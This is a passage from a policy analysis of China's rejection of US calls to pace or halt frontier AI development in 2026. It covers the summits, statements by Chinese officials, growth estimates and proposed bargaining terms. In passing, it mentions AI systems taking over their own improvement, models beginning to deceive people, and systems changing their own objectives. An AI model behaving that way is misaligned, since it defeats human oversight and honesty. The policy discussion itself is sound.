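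*‘Speed up their pace’* (Stan, 2026) reported a different objection on 18 September, from Huawei's chairman, Eric Xu. Xu, whose company sells the chips that Chinese laboratories would use to build faster, said that these laboratories could not yet see the risks that American ones described and should therefore speed up.

### Two summits and a forum

Xi Jinping visited Washington in late September. *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee, 2026) lists two results on AI, both announced by the White House. The governments would hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next meeting by November, and set up a channel for telling each other about incidents. Neither side agreed to slow anything down. President Donald Trump had written before the visit that AI would be a big topic, "but I want to leave it exactly where it is", and that China took the same position. Xi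 said that AI must stay under human control.

The two presidents discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) reports that Trump spoke of agreement on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. China's account repeated the point about human control. According to Voice of America, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement after the talks included this. Such a rule would limit how armies use models but would not slow anyone's training.

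Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026) proposes five principles for legislation, which Mowshowitz (2026) sets out in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside the companies, a speed limit to stop AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing. The speed limit might mean waiting 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to build the next one. Amodei, the best-known advocate of pacing, also opposes a halt. He described stopping or pausing AI as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because, he argues, authoritarian states must not build it first.

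Amodei and Altman, who published an essay the same day, both said their companies had already slowed some work. Faisal (2026) reports in *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks, to January 2027, to improve security and clean up training data. The delay is some evidence against Ma's prediction, though six weeks is short.

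The Chinese response that drew the most attention came two days later, at a forum in Hong Kong organised by universities from Hong Kong, Beijing and Singapore. Gao Wen, who directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on a national advisory committee on AI, said that "development is paramount". Faisal, drawing on the South China Morning Post's report of 3 December, writes that Gao opposed restrictions that hold back AI because of "one concern or another". Gong Ke, who had stressed adoption over AGI at Davos in January, said that evidence and the market should decide how fast AI develops, rather than a few company chiefs.

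The headline *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* (Kanchwala, 2026) overstates the speakers' authority. Gao and Gong are senior advisers whose views probably carry weight in Beijing, but neither can commit the government. Xinhua's report on the forum's opening day leaves out the argument over slowing down and quotes university leaders on cooperation and trustworthy AI.

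### Does Beijing fear losing growth?

Beijing might have refused because it expects that China would give up larger gains in a halt than the halt's supporters assume. Gao's slogan and Xu's advice to build faster both fit this explanation. But under the proposals of September and November, China would have given up far less than under a halt.

If a new generation of models arrives every six months, adding a 90-day wait to each would slow progress by a third. Under the growth and adoption assumptions used earlier for a full halt, China would lose about 1.7 percent of output in the fifth year in the fast case and 0.4 percent in the slow case, compared with 5 and 1.25 percent from the halt. Even these figures assume the wait would bind China. An American law would bind American companies, so Chinese developers would lose only some of the advances they copy or distil.

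Fear of losing growth also doesn't match what most of the critics said. The Commerce Ministry and the Global Times complained about hegemony and containment, and none of the Chinese critics quoted in these reports put a figure on lost output. Fear of losing growth would be a much stronger explanation if Beijing had been rejecting a twenty-year halt, but nobody in this exchange proposed one.

### Permanent second place

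A month after Amodei's first essay, Goldstein and Salib (2026) offered a simpler explanation in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, arguing that China will not accept a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place. On this account, Beijing would refuse because of its ranking, even if a slowdown reduced China's output very little.

Most of the record is consistent with Beijing rejecting a slowdown because it would lock in the American lead. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator quoted by Stan, complained that Amodei wanted China's cooperation on pacing while openly seeking to widen that lead. In a Fortune report carried by ChinaTechNews, *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026), George Chen of the Asia Group, a consultancy, says that Xi regards AI as a once-in-a-lifetime chance to change the technological balance of power. A leader who thinks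 that way would object to such a deal even if every factory in China kept its productivity gains.

There are two reasons for caution. Beijing loses nothing by accusing Washington of hegemony, and might do so whatever its real motive. The argument also depends on where China expects to be without a deal. It should oppose a deal that freezes the present gap if it expects to catch up, but welcome one if it expects to fall further behind. The American lead in compute, roughly nine to one, gives Beijing some reason to expect to fall further behind. Chinese state media are more hopeful. Qi cites Stanford's 2026 AI Index, which found the best American models only 2.7 percent ahead in overall performance. If the gap widened over the next year, Beijing might start to find such a deal more attractive, although pride could make that hard to admit.

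### Holding out for a better offer

Even a government willing to slow down might reject the first offer. Suppose a deal would cost China 1 percent of output, but Washington would lift chip controls to get it, which would be worth 3 percent to China. If Beijing announced that it didn't mind slowing down, Washington would have less reason to lift the controls. Beijing also has a reason to wait, because Chinese companies can catch up without a deal if American ones slow down on their own.

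Beijing has behaved somewhat like a government that wants to keep its options open. It agreed to the dialogue and the incident channel within two weeks of the "fear-mongering" reply. Paul Triolo, of the advisory firm DGA, told Fortune that Xi wanted a "serious dialogue on frontier AI model safety", though the two sides were a long way from any agreement. But a government that is bargaining usually says eventually what it wants in return, and the public record contains no Chinese offer to slow down in exchange for chips. Beijing may have made such an offer in private. It may also have seen nobody to bargain with, since Trump had refused a slowdown as firmly as anyone in China. On the day of Guo's reply, Trump wrote that the only guardrail the United States needed was a strong and smart president.

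### Political control and fast adoption

Channing Lee, of the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, believes that the United States and China are having different debates. Americans weigh speed against safety, arguing about how fast models should improve relative to people's ability to test and secure them. In China, Lee argues, the main tension is between speed and political control. Officials want AI to spread quickly through the economy, but they worry that it will weaken the Communist Party's hold on information, data and social order.

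Lee's main evidence is an essay that Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published in September. Chen named six categories of AI risk, beginning with political security. He warned that hostile forces could use fake video and automated accounts to turn people against each other, and that a convincing fake of a senior leader could cause unrest. He proposed stronger Party leadership, tighter control of data and online information, better monitoring of risks, and more Chinese technology, but did not propose slowing development.

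A halt would do little about the dangers that Chen puts first. Existing models can already make convincing fake videos, and a halt would leave them in use. Better models might make such fakes cheaper or harder to detect, but censors would have to deal with them with or without a halt. Lee writes that the state security ministry and the internet regulator favor control. The state planning body and the industry ministry, which carry out AI Plus, favor speed. No powerful ministry has the job of arguing for slower frontier training, and Lee finds little sign that the armed forces want restraint either.

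Lee's account explains well why the Foreign Ministry could answer a question about slowing down without discussing speed, but it explains the anger less well. If a slowdown were simply irrelevant to Beijing's concerns, officials would probably be bored by it and would have had no need to call it a plot for hegemony. The account also has to allow for the internet regulator's latest governance framework, which recognises both loss of control and the use of AI to make biological weapons as risks. At least some Chinese officials are asking the same question as American supporters of pacing, though they have less power than those who run the industrial and security ministries.

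### Distrust of the proposers

Chinese critics also gave reasons to distrust the people making the offer. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. Fudan University's analysis of an earlier policy essay by Amodei describes the essay as partly about public policy but also as a way to build Anthropic's credibility and strengthen its market position. Shengyu Liu, an engineer at DeepSeek, wrote that frontier AI should be open and cheap for everyone, and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI could be trusted to make it so. Boris Babic of the University of Hong Kong called the September essay an attempt to hang on to a "vanishing market lead".

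The chip controls made this distrust worse. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute told the Associated Press that Beijing had an obvious question: if Washington wants help with frontier safety while restricting China's access to frontier compute, "what exactly does that cooperation look like?"

Distrust probably explains much of the tone in September, but it can't be the whole explanation, because Gao and Gong objected to slowing down itself, whoever proposed it. Nobody has tested how much the proposers matter by having someone else, such as the United Nations or a group of Chinese scientists, propose a halt on the same terms.

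### A gift to China or a trap?

Many Americans reject a slowdown for the opposite reason, that it would help China. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, argues that a country can win in AI either by producing the open-weight models that everyone else builds on or by reaching superintelligence first. Leavy thinks Amodei's plan would damage America's chances of both. Inspections, tests before release and an owner who can withdraw a model are hard to combine with open weights. Alibaba's Qwen had three billion downloads in six months, and developing countries are building on Chinese models.

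American politicians made a shorter version of the argument. Mike Johnson, the speaker of the House of Representatives, said that the United States would lose its edge over China under a moratorium. Trump said the country was "leading China in AI" and should keep its lead, according to another Global Times report, *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026).

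A slowdown can help or hurt China, depending on who slows down and by how much. The table uses invented speeds to show what happens after a year if the United States starts with a lead worth six months of progress at normal speed.

| Who slows down | American progress | Chinese progress | American lead after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 12 months' worth | 12 months' worth | 6 months' worth |
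| Only the United States, to half speed | 6 | 12 | None |
| Both, to half speed | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| The United States to half speed, China to a quarter because of chip controls | 6 | 3 | 9 |

Leavy worries about the second row and the Global Times about the fourth, and each could be right about that case. The equal slowdown in the third row looks fair, but it is a problem for Beijing because it would make the American lead last twice as long without changing its size. At half speed, China would need a year to reach the present American position, instead of six months.

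A binding worldwide halt would remove one of Leavy's objections, since nobody could win a race to superintelligence if everyone had stopped. The objection about open-weight models would remain, because China would keep its popular models and American companies might find it hard to replace them without training new ones. On the other side, a halt would remove the growing lead in models described in the fourth row but leave the American lead in compute.

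These arguments are all about who would be ahead. Neither Leavy nor the Chinese Commerce Ministry asks how much the next generation of models would improve the work of hospitals, offices and factories. Beijing's refusal to slow down is therefore weak evidence that China would lose a lot of output in a halt, and the same goes for Washington's refusal and American output.

### Terms that might change Beijing's answer

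Goldstein and Salib argue that if China will not agree to be second forever, the United States should be ready to throttle China's AI development and should use that threat to get a deal that binds both sides. Their article's title calls this trading throttling for pacing.

The threat of severe chip controls works only if China can avoid them by agreeing to slow down. Suppose Beijing values an unrestricted race at 10, a mutual slowdown without severe controls at 8, a race under severe controls at 5, and a slowdown under severe controls at 4. It will refuse to slow down if it expects an unrestricted race otherwise. It will agree if refusing brings the severe controls and agreeing removes them. But if the controls stay even after it agrees, China would do better to keep racing. A good answer to Lizzi Lee's question is that cooperation would have to include some relief from the restrictions,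 or Beijing would get nothing for it.

Pressing Beijing with chip restrictions has practical difficulties. The United States already restricts advanced chips, so it has less left to threaten. Beijing's own limits on imports of Nvidia's H200 suggest that it will accept some shortage to build up its chip industry, and more pressure could speed up that effort. Chinese leaders would also need to believe that a later American president would keep the bargain.

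In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Eli Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project, an American research group, instead proposes pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, both to gain time and to show Beijing that the Americans are serious, then making an all-out effort to negotiate an international slowdown. Lifland thinks that making the risks very small would take many years of slowing down, far longer than the American lead, so an international agreement is probably necessary.

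A pause of this kind would answer the charge that American companies only want others to slow down. But Leavy fears it would also let Chinese companies catch up during the talks without China conceding anything. Lifland replies that if the talks fail and Beijing seems determined to race, the United States should resume, going as slowly as it can without losing and trying to slow China down as well. That prospect gives Beijing some reason to agree while the pause lasts. A six-week delay at Anthropic is too short to show whether any of this would work.

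A halt would come closest to meeting the Chinese objections if it let China catch up before progress stopped, lifted at least some chip controls in return for inspection, and applied the same limits in both countries. Barring only models stronger than the best existing one would meet the first condition, because Chinese developers could keep training until they matched it. Winning support for such terms in Washington would be hard, because they give up the lead that Johnson and Trump want to keep.

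Smaller agreements are more likely to come first. Triolo says the two governments still lack a common view of which models to test, how to test them and what role the state should play. George Chen expected the governments to discuss keeping AI from people who might attack banks or power grids. Amodei has suggested that, at a minimum, both countries promise not to use AI to develop biological weapons. None of this would slow frontier training, but inspectors would have to agree on how to examine a model before they could enforce a halt.

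Some Chinese experts already favour more restraint than Gao's slogan suggests. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects statements by officials and researchers, including a 2025 warning about "existential risks" once large models begin to deceive people. MIRI wants a halt and selected the most encouraging evidence, but Triolo also describes Chinese safety researchers as very worried about cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. Chinese academics have taken part in international safety initiatives, and the Shanghai AI Laboratory has drawn up "yellow lines" and "red lines" for dangerous capabilities.

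Even the Hong Kong panel was open to some limits. Xue Lan of Tsinghua, who chaired it, warned that developers might not know in advance when a model would exceed the boundaries they had set. Gong compared AI to civil aviation, where regulators keep a new aircraft on the ground until it passes its tests. Gao accepted restrictions on systems that can go beyond their original design or change their own objectives. That category might well include models that improve themselves, which Amodei's speed limit is meant to control.
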